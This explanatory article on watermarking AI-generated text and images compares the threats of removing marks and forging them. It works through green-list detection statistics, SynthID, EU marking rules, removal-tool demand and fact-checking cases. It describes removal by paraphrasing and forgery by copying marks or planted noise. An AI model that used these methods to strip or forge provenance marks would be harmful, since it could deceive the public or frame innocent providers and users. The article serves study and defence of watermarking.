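# Forging and removing watermarks on AI-generated and AI-edited content: which attack matters more

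## How keyed watermarks work and what the two attacks are

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a piece of content, such as the words of a text or the pixels of an image, that people don't notice but a matching program, the detector, can find. The name comes from papermaking, where mills worked wire patterns into their moulds from the thirteenth century on so that a sheet held to the light showed where it came from. Printers of banknotes later used the same technique against counterfeiters. Companies that run generative AI systems, called providers here, now embed watermarks in their output so that they can recognise it later.

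The mark depends on a secret value, the watermarking key. To anyone without the key, marked content should look like any other content. An attacker can try to remove the mark or forge it. Removal means changing marked content until the detector no longer finds the mark, as a student might do before handing in a chatbot's essay. Forgery, also called spoofing, means getting the detector to find the mark in content that the provider never produced. Someone might do this to blame a company for a vile text or to pass off a genuine photograph as AI-made. Many design choices that make one attack harder make the other easier, so designers have to decide which attack worries them more, and they disagree.

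Providers could instead guess from style, as commercial AI-text detectors do. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Zhao, Gunn et al., 2024), puts the false positive rate of such classifiers, the share of innocent content they wrongly flag, at about one in a thousand at best. That figure comes from limited datasets and isn't guaranteed to hold on other content. A watermark allows a much lower rate, which the provider can calculate in advance for text.

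### The green-list test

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a scheme that adds a watermark during this step, and researchers still study it more than any other.

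Before the model draws each token, the program feeds the key and the previous token into a scrambling function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The program uses this output to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, here of equal size. It then adds a small constant to the scores of the green tokens and lets the model draw as usual. The constant makes green tokens come up more often than they would without it when a dozen words would fit, but changes nothing when only one continuation makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The split changes with each token, so no word is always green and a reader sees nothing odd.

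Checking a text doesn't require the model at all. Whoever holds the key recomputes the list at each position and counts the green tokens. Somebody writing without the key should hit green about half the time. If T is the number of tokens, g the number of green ones and γ the green share of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the distance between the count and its expected value, measured in standard deviations.

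An unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain an average of 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = (130 − 100)/√50 = 4.24, and about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token text crosses at 129 green tokens. That threshold gives about 3 false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts. A teacher checking thirty essays would rarely see one, but a platform that screened a million human-written passages would wrongly flag about thirty.

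The calculation assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name forty times gets forty green tokens from one random assignment. The paper's remedy is to count each repeated pair only once.

A count of 130 is fairly low for marked text. In the paper's experiments, which used a small open model and passages of about 200 tokens, marked text averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4 percent of marked passages crossed the threshold. The misses were mostly texts that left the model little choice, such as passages memorised from its training data. Longer passages give much stronger evidence at the same proportion of green tokens. At 65 percent green, 50 tokens give a z of only 2.1, which is too low to prove the text is marked, while 1,000 tokens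 give 9.5.

To remove the mark from the example in which 130 of 200 tokens are green, an attacker rewords the passage until the count falls to, for example, 108. That gives z = 1.13, a score that about one in eight unmarked texts would reach by chance. The attacker doesn't need to know which words are green. Each replaced word has a new even chance of being green, and so does the word after it, because its list depended on the word that changed. Blind edits therefore move the count towards 100. On average, scattered changes to about 73 tokens would bring it down to 108, though a count of 128 would already be below the threshold. The mark is harder to remove from long, strongly marked texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text that is entirely green. If an attacker who knows every list changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way possible, 600 green tokens remain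 and z is still 6.3.

To forge a watermark, an attacker starts with a text that has about 100 green tokens and has to raise the count to 130 while keeping the text's message. Blind edits don't help, because the expected count stays at 100 however many the attacker makes. At least under this scheme, a forger has to learn something about which words are green after which others, while a remover can succeed with blind edits.

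### Text and image marks that work differently

The text watermarks that large providers now use work differently from green lists. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) separates schemes that make some tokens likelier from schemes that leave every probability unchanged and use the key only to decide which token the model draws. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, is of the second kind. The model draws several candidate tokens, and keyed pseudorandom scores decide a knockout tournament between them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as random as ever for the players, but somebody who knows pi can tell from a record of the game where the moves came from. Detection still tests whether the text agrees with the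 key more often than chance allows, so the reasoning behind the arithmetic above still applies, with removal lowering the agreement and forgery raising it.

Image watermarks work differently from text watermarks, because a provider usually has a finished picture and no sequence of word choices to steer. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder adds a faint pattern to the finished image, and the decoder scores an image for that pattern. Training applies random crops, compression, rotations, filters and similar changes to the image between the encoder and the decoder, so the networks learn a pattern that survives them while keeping visible change below a set limit. The watermark can also carry a payload, a short message such as which model or customer made the image. A version that Google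 offers to partners holds 136 bits.

No formula like the one for z gives the chance of a false alarm here. Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by comparing a new image's score with the scores of held-out images, marked and unmarked, and they let the detector abstain when the evidence is unclear. The secret in a trained image watermark is largely the weights of the networks, rather than one number as in the green-list scheme. An attacker who has the decoder's weights can calculate which tiny pixel changes raise or lower its score without finding a key.

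Other image schemes embed the mark during generation. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, start from random noise and clean it up step by step into a picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that plant a keyed pattern in the starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards from the picture to estimate that noise, then looks for the pattern in it.

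### Defining the attacks

We can define the attacks more strictly using the key, k, and the detector, D, which takes a piece of content and returns yes or no.

| Attack | Whose content the attacker starts from | What the attacker may change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Marked content x from the provider | Anything that leaves the result as useful as x | A new version x′ for which D answers no |
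| Forgery | Content the provider did not produce | Anything that keeps the attacker's message or picture intact | Content x′ for which D answers yes |
| Key extraction | Any samples or detector answers within reach | No content need change | The key k, or an imitation good enough to do its work |

The condition about usefulness is there because the definitions would be empty without it. Anybody can "remove" a mark by deleting the file.

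Zhao and colleagues treat extracting the key as significantly harder than forging or removing a watermark, and as unnecessary for either. An attacker who has the key can usually do both at will, but many attackers manage one or the other with only a rough idea of what the key does.

Designers try to prove, or at least measure, how well a watermark resists each attack. Robustness is the mark's ability to survive a particular class of changes, such as compression or light rewording. After those changes, the detector should miss a marked text or image at most a small fraction of the time. No watermark can be robust against every change, because one possible change is to replace the content with something unrelated, and a detector that still found the mark would find it in anything. Unforgeability is broader because it covers every efficient attacker without the key, whatever the method. None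 should have more than a negligible chance of producing new content that tests as marked. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers mostly establish robustness by experiment, whereas unforgeability can rest on the same kind of proof as a digital signature.

A low false positive rate does not make a watermark unforgeable. The figure of 3 in 100,000 applies to people who write without regard to the key, and is not a bound on how often someone who is trying to trigger the detector will succeed.

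The phrase "content the provider did not produce" is ambiguous when an attacker edits marked text. Suppose an attacker inserts the word "not" into one sentence of a marked chatbot answer. The count of green tokens barely changes, so the detector still finds the watermark, as it should if the watermark is robust. Yet the formal definition that Zhao and colleagues use counts the edited text as a forgery, because it doesn't match word for word anything the system returned. They also mention a looser definition under which only content dissimilar to the provider's output counts.

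### What the attacker knows

The difficulty of either attack depends on what information and tools the attacker has. Most watermarking research starts from the rule, published by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Watermark designers adopted this rule long before generative AI. *On the Security of a Revised Fragile Watermarking Scheme* (2015), which examines watermarks designed to break when someone tampers with an image, already treats it as a requirement.

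The practical case for the rule is strong. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly explained how their text watermarks work, and an outsider can identify an undisclosed scheme with a few queries to the model. This is why Carmona and colleagues call Kerckhoffs's principle "not a pessimistic assumption". Designs also leak through staff, partners and released software. A provider can replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked design used in all its products.

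Watermarks fit the rule less well than ciphers do. Cao and colleagues write only that image watermarking "loosely aligns" with it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) argues that watermarking violates the principle by default, because giving other people a detector also gives them what they need to remove or forge the mark. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) describes a second problem, in which an attacker who knows everything but the key recovers the marked starting noise from somebody's image and generates a new image from it. Keeping the key secret doesn't prevent this forgery, because the attacker reuses noise that is already marked.

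Attackers also differ in what they can access. At a minimum, they have marked samples, which anyone with a chatbot account can collect, and ordinary unmarked text from any source. Carmona and colleagues give their attacker both of these and its own language model, but no access to the detector.

Pairs of the same image before and after marking are more useful to an attacker, who can subtract one from the other to expose the pattern. They matter most for marks like Google's that are added to a finished image. These pairs normally stay inside the company, but Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider who sells marking as a service gives them to every customer.

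An attacker who can query the detector can submit a draft, see the verdict, adjust the draft and try again. A detector that returns a score reveals more than one that returns yes or no, because the score shows whether the last change helped. The next level of access is to the model weights. Somebody who runs the generator on their own machine may be able to switch off the watermarking, and somebody who has an image decoder can calculate an attack directly. The last level is access to the key itself, which lets an attacker forge or remove a green-list watermark by choosing words from known lists.

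Many attack papers assume an attacker who knows less than Kerckhoffs's principle allows. Paraphrasing a text with another language model, or passing an image through another image generator, requires no knowledge of the scheme. *MetaSeal* (2025), a defence against image forgery, is closer to the principle and assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm and has marked samples but doesn't know the internal parameters of the networks. Some papers give the attacker more access than is realistic. The attacker in *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) controls several accounts and reads the model's full probabilities for the next token, although public interfaces return only the top few, and the paper acknowledges that this is an idealisation. An attack that succeeds with little knowledge reveals a serious weakness in the scheme, but the failure of such an attack is only weak evidence of safety, because a better-informed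 attacker may still succeed.

### One key or two

The green-list scheme uses the same key to make a mark and to check for one. Anyone given a detector to run at home could therefore forge the mark, so the provider has to keep the detector behind a service that answers queries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend monitoring that service for users who submit many small variations of the same text.

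A watermark can also work like a digital signature, in which a private key signs and a matching public key verifies. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by defining separate keys for generation, detection and attribution, though they note that in many actual schemes some or all of the keys are identical. A publicly verifiable watermark would let anyone check a mark that only the provider could have made, and researchers have built such watermarks for language models.

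Signed metadata already uses a key pair, but the signature is stored outside the content itself. The C2PA standard attaches a cryptographically signed record of origin to a file. The record is hard to fake without the signing key, but a screenshot of the content does not include it.

### Who marks what

Google has watermarked images with SynthID since 2023. By October 2025, the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and Gowal and colleagues report that it covers all of the company's AI-generated imagery. Text from Gemini and audio from Google's music model also carry SynthID watermarks.

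OpenAI adopted SynthID, Google's image watermark, on 19 May 2026. Images from ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's programming interface (API) now carry it alongside C2PA metadata, and supported audio has carried it since 31 July, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026). In October, OpenAI began watermarking text under a European Union marking duty. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds the text watermark, textGrain, to eligible output in the EU and lets API customers elsewhere opt in. OpenAI's own tests show that editing can weaken textGrain (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

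On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text with its own key, which it applies worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the supported models, which by early December included older ones back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Image files made with Claude get C2PA metadata but no watermark. Anthropic's text detector is open only to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, whereas anyone can use OpenAI's tool to check images and audio.

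## The case for putting removal first

People who would put removal first argue that a watermark exists to let anyone who comes across the content find out that AI made or changed it. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real has the most reason to defeat this, and needs to remove the mark. Forging one would not help, because a fake picture with a forged mark still tests as AI-made.

Their second argument is that removal is less likely to be noticed than forgery. When somebody removes a watermark, the detector finds nothing, just as it would in an ordinary photograph, so nobody has a reason to look further. A forged watermark points to a named company, which has an interest in denying that it made the content and can check its records before it does.

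This second argument only works if the provider has records to check. Anthropic's text mark holds no information about the user or the chat, so finding the mark doesn't identify a particular conversation. A provider could log its output or store fingerprints, which are compact descriptions that let it match later copies. The EU's code of practice on marking leaves both optional. A provider that keeps neither will struggle to prove that it didn't generate a forgery.

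Cheap tools can keep social platforms from labelling AI-generated pictures. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) describes a test in China by reporters at *Southern Metropolis Daily*. They bought two label-removal tools on a second-hand marketplace, where most such tools cost between 1 and 10 yuan, and subscribed to a similar app. They then generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted them on several social platforms, all of which labelled the pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes. When the reporters ran the pictures through the tools and reposted them, the labels no longer appeared. Within days the invented jewellery brand had gained followers, one commenter had asked how to buy the earrings, and another had proposed a business deal.

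The test is weaker evidence about keyed watermarks. The tools mostly rewrote metadata and roughened the image's texture, and an engineer the reporters interviewed said a real hidden watermark would survive both. The platforms missed the pictures because their routine checks rely on metadata, and even a very robust watermark doesn't help if a platform doesn't look for it. Inspecting the pixels of every upload would be expensive and slow.

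### What European law asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

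The wording of the duty favours the removal-first view. A provider whose marks disappear at the first edit risks breaching the duty, because its output is no longer detectable. If somebody forges the provider's mark on another person's text, the provider's own output is as detectable as before.

The details are in a voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues ask for two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, on images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Plain text that people copy and paste can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, which signatories must apply to passages longer than 200 tokens. According to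 the Code, a watermark in free text may be less reliable at that length than in a very long text.

Signatories also promise robustness against two kinds of change. The first is ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, or printing and scanning. For text, the Code's examples include paraphrasing and translating a passage into another language and back. This is a lot to ask, since Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes its mark. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think*, the law professor Edwards (2026) concludes that text providers can comply, because the Act demands only what is technically feasible.

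The second kind of change is hostile. Signatories have to assess how well their marks resist "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification" (regeneration means having another AI model recreate the content). Copying a mark from one piece of content to another is forgery, so the Code covers both attacks. Its test of success suits forgery better than removal, because signatories must measure whether their systems can tell that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where content came from, and a clean removal leaves no mark to inspect. The Code separately requires reliability, the ability to distinguish the provider's content from everything else, which also fails if outsiders can add the mark at will. The Code as a whole therefore doesn't prove that removal should come first.

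European law does little to stop makers of removal tools. Edwards points out that Article 50(2) binds only providers, although a provider might argue that a remover breaches its terms of service. Signatories agree not to sell or promote tools for circumventing marks, and to forbid their users to tamper with metadata, but a hobbyist who has signed nothing can still publish a remover. China's labelling rules, as 尹 describes them, forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. So in Europe, resistance to removal has to come mostly from the design of the mark.

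### The rush for removal tools

Such tools appeared within days of the news about Claude. Keverenge's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text, and it’ll follow* (2026) reported on 11 August that the watermark was coming, three days before Anthropic published its full explanation. By 13 August, one remover on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than 4,500 stars, a rough measure of interest, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026) reported that the most popular remover had over 14,000 stars on 19 August and that American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60 percent in a week. Another tool, MarkScrub, reportedly went from no users to 8,500 in a day, according to 林's *人工智慧浮水印攻防戰 繞過工具迅速湧現挑戰AI辨識* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of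 foreign press reports.

Hardly anyone could show that the removal tools worked. SC Media found that they often strip metadata or hidden characters, which does nothing to a watermark in the choice of words, because removing that takes substantial rewriting. Guillaume Meyer, the Paris entrepreneur behind the most popular remover, built the first version in about five hours and admitted early on that the rewriting didn't work yet. The version Stanciuc described on 19 August did rewrite the text but came with no guarantee. Anthropic had not yet released a detector, so neither Meyer nor his users could check the result.

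The August rush is therefore good evidence of demand for removal, but poor evidence of how strong the watermark is. None of the tools in these reports offered to add Claude's mark to other text, which fits the idea that far more people want to remove marks than add them, though someone planning to frame a company probably wouldn't look for a tool in public. The demand also predates August. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* had already found half a dozen websites that would remove the visible logo from videos made by Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, in a few minutes.

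Not everyone who downloads the tool intends to deceive. Meyer told reporters that he supports attribution but objects to the method because it "treats authorship as a binary thing" and marks text whether Claude wrote it or only helped to edit it. Some subscribers cancelled for the same reason. Anthropic replies that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a light proofread may leave too little to detect. A translation, however, carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote every sentence of the original. That person has a reason to remove the mark without wanting to mislead anyone about who did the thinking.

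### The McConnell photographs

A case from the month before suggests that many people who spread fakes don't bother to remove watermarks. Mitch McConnell, a senior United States senator, went to hospital in June 2026 after an emergency call and then stayed out of public view. On 7 July an account on X posted a picture that seemed to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the picture through OpenAI's public checking tool, which found a SynthID mark linking it to OpenAI's products. The fact-checking site Snopes also found the mark. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* credits the mark's durability, since it survived screenshots as the picture spread on Reddit and X.

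Payne also noted tubes that connected to nothing and found no credible news report of the scene, but the mark gave a quick and definite answer, and fact-checkers have relied on such answers since. Lead Stories' *Image Is NOT Real Photo Of Merz And Epstein* (2026) traced a picture of the German chancellor with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein to Google's AI through a mark in the picture's earliest versions. Lead Stories' *FAKE Caitlyn Jenner Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison* (2026) relied on OpenAI's mark, and its *FAKE 'Maui Sunset' Photo Shows Clinton, Obama And Epstein Together* (2026) relied on a tool that reported the use of Google AI. Snopes says SynthID now features in practically all its stories debunking fake images, but advises against relying on the mark alone.

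These successes don't show how often people remove marks. Fact-checkers can report the marks they find, but a fake whose mark was removed looks just like one that never had a mark. The cases do show that some political fakes reach a wide audience with the mark intact, and that a mark's ability to survive a screenshot is very useful in practice.

A missing mark is weak evidence that a photograph is real. On 12 July McConnell's office released a real photograph of him with his wife, and people on social media called it AI-generated. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, checked it with OpenAI's and Google's tools, and neither found a mark. That didn't prove the photograph was real, because another company's model might have made it or somebody might have removed the mark. McCullough had to ask two forensic experts, who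 examined features such as the pixels, faces and lighting and found no sign of AI. People also shared a sharp close-up of garbled newsprint as proof that the photograph was fake. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear In Mitch McConnell's Proof Of*, found that an AI "enhancement" had invented the text.

Advocates of robustness can also cite this episode. If marks were nearly universal and very hard to remove, a missing mark would be real evidence that a photograph was genuine. The danger is that the public will treat it as evidence before then. Ziv (2026) warns in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that marks and detectors may create false confidence in content that appears genuine. Anyone who removed a mark undetected would benefit from that confidence.

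### Fakes from models that never mark

The main objection to putting removal first is that a deceiver can use a model that doesn't add a watermark, and then has nothing to remove. The Next Web points out that images from open-source models and from companies outside the SynthID programme don't carry its watermark. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major maker of language models that declined to sign the European code, according to City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*. The AI Act still applies to xAI, but whatever the law requires, people can run a model at home with watermarking switched off.

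Let c be the share of fakes that come from tools that mark their output, and r the share of those in which the mark survives. A detector can expose at most c × r of all fakes. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 60 percent and r is 70 percent, which puts the limit at 42 percent. Making the mark impossible to remove would raise the limit to 60 percent, but the other 40 percent of fakes would still carry no mark. If unremovable marks also drove enough deceivers to unmarked models that c fell to 42 percent, the limit would return to 42 percent.

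For text the objection is stronger still, because an unmarked model can also remove the mark from a marked model's output. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a fairly weak unmarked model can do this by paraphrasing the passage. Theory also gives reason to doubt that any mark can withstand a sufficiently capable attacker. Raschka agrees that rewording with another model works but notes that so many blind changes may make the text worse. That risk will deter someone who paid for a good model because of its prose more than it will deter a spammer.

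The usual reply is that most people aren't determined attackers. Edwards expects the unscrupulous to evade marks and free-speech enthusiasts to find services without them. But he thinks most ordinary users will avoid dubious removal apps, so marks will probably stay useful in everyday consumer and commercial life. The fake McConnell picture supports this, since whoever made it used one of the most popular tools and left the mark in. In the arithmetic, c stays high as long as switching is a nuisance. Edwards adds that a lawyer who found evidence that somebody had used a removal tool would treat it as a smoking gun, so trying to remove a mark can itself be risky.

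Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, doubts that there is much deception to prevent. Masnick argues that the fear of deepfakes was overblown, that people have rightly called out most AI-altered content, and that marks will mainly be used to accuse people who use AI reasonably. But fact-checkers at Snopes and Lead Stories now rely partly on surviving marks to call out such content, so their record can't show that marks are unnecessary. The worry about accusations is harder to dismiss, because a text mark that survives more editing will also stay on text that a person has largely rewritten.

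If the benefit of watermarking comes mostly from casual users, a mark mainly needs to survive screenshots, compression and light editing. A mark that does so and is on by default in the most popular products would catch most of these users. Making it withstand an expert as well would add much less, because an expert can use a model that never marks its output.

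## The case for putting forgery first

People who would put forgery first argue that a forged mark can leave people worse informed than if nobody had ever built a detector, because it adds false evidence that points to someone who did nothing. Removing a mark takes evidence away, so a fact-checker has to rely on the pixels, the source and the plausibility of the story, as everyone did before watermarks existed.

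A hypothetical example shows how much more forgery than removal can weaken the evidence from a detection. Suppose a provider's mark survives on 70 percent of the disputed pictures that its system made, and the detector wrongly finds the mark on one in a million of the rest. A detection is then 700,000 times as likely for a picture from that provider as for any other picture. If attackers strip nine out of ten surviving marks, the ratio falls to 70,000, and a detection is still about as good as proof. If they instead leave those marks in place and forge the mark on one in a thousand of the other pictures, the ratio falls to about 700. If they forge it on one in twenty, the ratio falls to 14, and a fact-checker who started at even odds that a picture came from the provider would be wrong about one detection in fifteen.

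The ratio doesn't count the fakes that the detector misses. In this example, stripping marks hides a further 63 percent of the provider's pictures from the detector, which matters a great deal if many of them are meant to deceive. The comparison also depends on people treating a missing mark as no evidence either way. If they take it as a sign that a picture is real, as Ziv fears, removal misleads them too.

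### Who a forged mark harms

*WMCopier* (2025), which describes a way to copy image watermarks, warns that forged marks on illicit content could damage the reputation and legal standing of providers that had no part in making it. Governments may also forge watermarks. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) expect that states wanting to pass off content as an enemy's will work as hard at forging the enemy's watermarks as they do at subverting its ciphers.

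Once outsiders can forge a company's watermark, the company can also blame a forger for vile content that its own model produced. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the watermark on genuine output then no longer proves where that output came from.

Forgery does more personal harm when a watermark identifies an account. In *Warfare*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) study services that hide a different string of bits in each customer's images. The provider reads the string from a suspicious image and attributes the image to the customer whose string is close enough. Compression can flip a few bits, so the provider has to accept near matches, which means a forger can get a few wrong too. If 90 of 100 bits must match, for example, ten can be wrong. The attacker can collect marked images from the victim's social media account, since people like to post what they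 have made and tag the service they used. Those samples are enough to imitate the victim's string on other images. If the attacker adds it to a vile image, the provider traces that image to the victim.

A mark that holds nothing about the user, such as Anthropic's, can't frame a particular customer.

A witness with a real photograph has the least protection. *Security vulnerability in AI image recognition*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes how researchers there altered real photographs so that a detector classified them as AI-generated. They shifted edges slightly and added a little blurring, and needed only one watermarked image to copy from. They attacked watermarks embedded in a diffusion model's starting noise, so the result doesn't directly apply to a watermark like Google's. Wang and colleagues show the same attack on a real photograph from the American military's public image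 library.

In July 2026, Mitch McConnell's office released a real photograph that many people took for AI. If a forger had circulated a copy with a planted watermark, OpenAI's or Google's tool could have appeared to confirm the conspiracy theory instead of finding nothing. McConnell's office could have produced the original file, and a detector would have found no watermark in it, but an accuser could have replied that his staff had removed it. A clean original therefore helps the victim of a forgery less as watermarks become easier to remove.

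Such forgeries would also help people who want to disown real evidence. Wang and colleagues connect this to the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when fakes are common enough for them to dismiss a genuine picture as another fake. If the picture carries a forged watermark, a politician caught on camera can invite reporters to check for the mark instead of only asserting that the picture is AI-made.

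### Marks that vouch for a photograph

The worry about forgery is older than generative AI. By the end of the 1990s, researchers treated authentication (showing that a picture is what its source released) as a separate problem from protecting copyright. Lin and Delp (2001), in *A Review of Fragile Image Watermarks*, distinguish robust marks, which resist attempts to destroy them, from fragile marks, which break when somebody changes the image. Robust marks suit owners who want to prove that a copied picture is theirs, while fragile marks suit courts, hospitals and news agencies that want to know whether anyone has edited a picture since its source marked it.

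A typical fragile scheme divides the picture into small blocks. It computes a short code for each block from the pixels and a secret key, then hides the code in the block's least significant bits, where nobody can see it. A checker later recomputes the codes. If somebody has replaced a face, the codes in that part of the picture no longer match, so the checker can tell that the picture has changed and where.

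When a mark vouches for content, the owner wants it to stay, and an attacker gains little by removing it. *Secure hybrid robust watermarking resistant against tampering and copy attack* (Deguillaume, Voloshynovskiy and Pun, 2003) explains that these marks need less robustness because people can treat a picture that has lost its mark as not authentic. The attacker would rather change the picture while keeping the mark, or copy the mark to another picture. For authentication, *Fragile Watermarking Using the VW2D Watermark* (Wolfgang and Delp, 2001) therefore calls for a mark that most attacks easily destroy, but adds that "embedding a false mark must be practically impossible".

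Two papers from 2000 showed that existing schemes fell far short of that. *Counterfeiting attacks on oblivious block-wise independent invisible watermarking schemes* (Holliman and Memon, 2000) examined schemes that mark each block of an image separately. Each block's code authenticates only that block, so an attacker can assemble a new picture from blocks the owner has already marked. Every block passes the check, and the attacker never needs the key. Deguillaume and colleagues note that an attacker with enough marked images can fabricate arbitrary pictures this way.

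The other paper, *Watermark copy attack* (Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel, 2000), dealt with robust marks, many of which are a faint, noise-like pattern added to the pixels. The attacker uses a noise-removal filter to estimate the pattern, adapts the estimate to a different picture and adds it there. This requires neither the key nor any knowledge of the algorithm, and it worked very well on both commercial and non-commercial schemes. The attack is possible because the pattern doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so it is just as valid on another picture.

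Deguillaume and colleagues use the example of a passport to explain why someone would copy another person's mark onto the wrong picture. If a robust mark makes a passport valid, a criminal can produce a fake and copy the mark from a real one. They recommend making the mark depend on the content, an idea that designers of AI watermarks have taken up again. Researchers are also studying the copy attack again. Kinakh, Pulfer and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original attack, examine copying and removal for marks made with machine learning in *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (2024).

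Lin and Delp also complained that in the vast majority of fragile schemes, anyone who could check a mark could also make one. Many AI watermarks still have this problem. A 1993 design for a "trustworthy" camera used a digital signature instead, but Deguillaume and colleagues object that converting the file to another format destroys the signature. C2PA metadata has much the same weakness today.

Unlike a passport, an AI watermark usually warns people about content instead of vouching for it, so the argument from incentives applies most directly where a mark is supposed to reassure. Gleichauf and Geer cite a White House fact sheet of October 2023 that presented watermarking and content authentication as ways for Americans to know that messages from their government were authentic. Someone faking a government notice would have a strong reason to add such a mark and no reason to remove one.

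The copy attack matters even when a mark is only a warning. Deguillaume and colleagues argue that because of this attack, a person who finds a mark can't be sure it belongs to the content that carries it. They were writing about copyright marks, which people don't read as a guarantee of truth, but the argument applies equally to a mark that means "AI made this".

### Forgeries that fail quietly

Wang and colleagues (November 2026) are concerned with forgeries that fail. Forgery may be easier to notice than removal when it works, but a detector that resists forgery usually does so by finding no valid mark, the same result it gives for millions of ordinary photographs. The provider therefore doesn't learn that somebody is trying to copy its mark, how often they try, or which of its images they are copying from.

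Wang and colleagues argue that a provider needs to know about an attempted forgery as much as it needs the detector to reject it. The provider suffers the harm and is the only party that can act on it, by investigating abuse, replacing the key or warning platforms. They compare this to computer security, where administrators log attempted break-ins as well as block them. A provider that learns of forgery only when an attempt succeeds will start responding after the damage is done. Their own design reports most of the forgeries they tried.

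Gleichauf and Geer had applied a similar rule to watermarks in 2024. They write that "no silent failure" is a core tenet of security design, meaning that people should be able to tell when an attacker has broken a defence. A clean removal is also a silent failure, so the rule alone doesn't favour the forgery-first view. Forgery differs in practice because a forger often has to carry over part of a genuine mark, and a detector can look for a genuine mark on the wrong content.

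False alarms can also do harm. Wang and colleagues require that compression and other harmless processing rarely trigger an alarm, because false reports would flood the provider or implicate innocent users. Alarms are supposed to prevent users from being wrongly implicated.

### Forging a mark to stay out of training data

Some forgers may have aims other than deceiving readers. Developers try to keep AI-made images out of training data because models trained on too much synthetic material get worse, a problem known as model collapse. BitMark, a research watermark, is meant to help a company recognise its own output and exclude it from later training.

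Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, point out that a photographer could use this filter to their advantage. If the photographer adds the watermark to real pictures, the company's filter classifies them as synthetic and discards them. Müller and colleagues call this "Watermark Mimicry".

This motive matters because it could be common. The August rush for removal tools suggested little demand for forgery, but artists who object to AI training might want to forge marks, and many would feel they were protecting their work. Their forgeries would still make the mark less reliable for everyone else. If a holiday photograph with a forged mark ever comes into dispute, it counts towards the one in a thousand in the arithmetic above, just as a malicious forgery does.

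Researchers have demonstrated this, but their paper gives no evidence that photographers are doing it. It would work only against a developer that filters its training data by that mark. It would also have a drawback for anyone who sells photographs, since a client who ran the detector would conclude that AI had made the pictures.

### Trust and records

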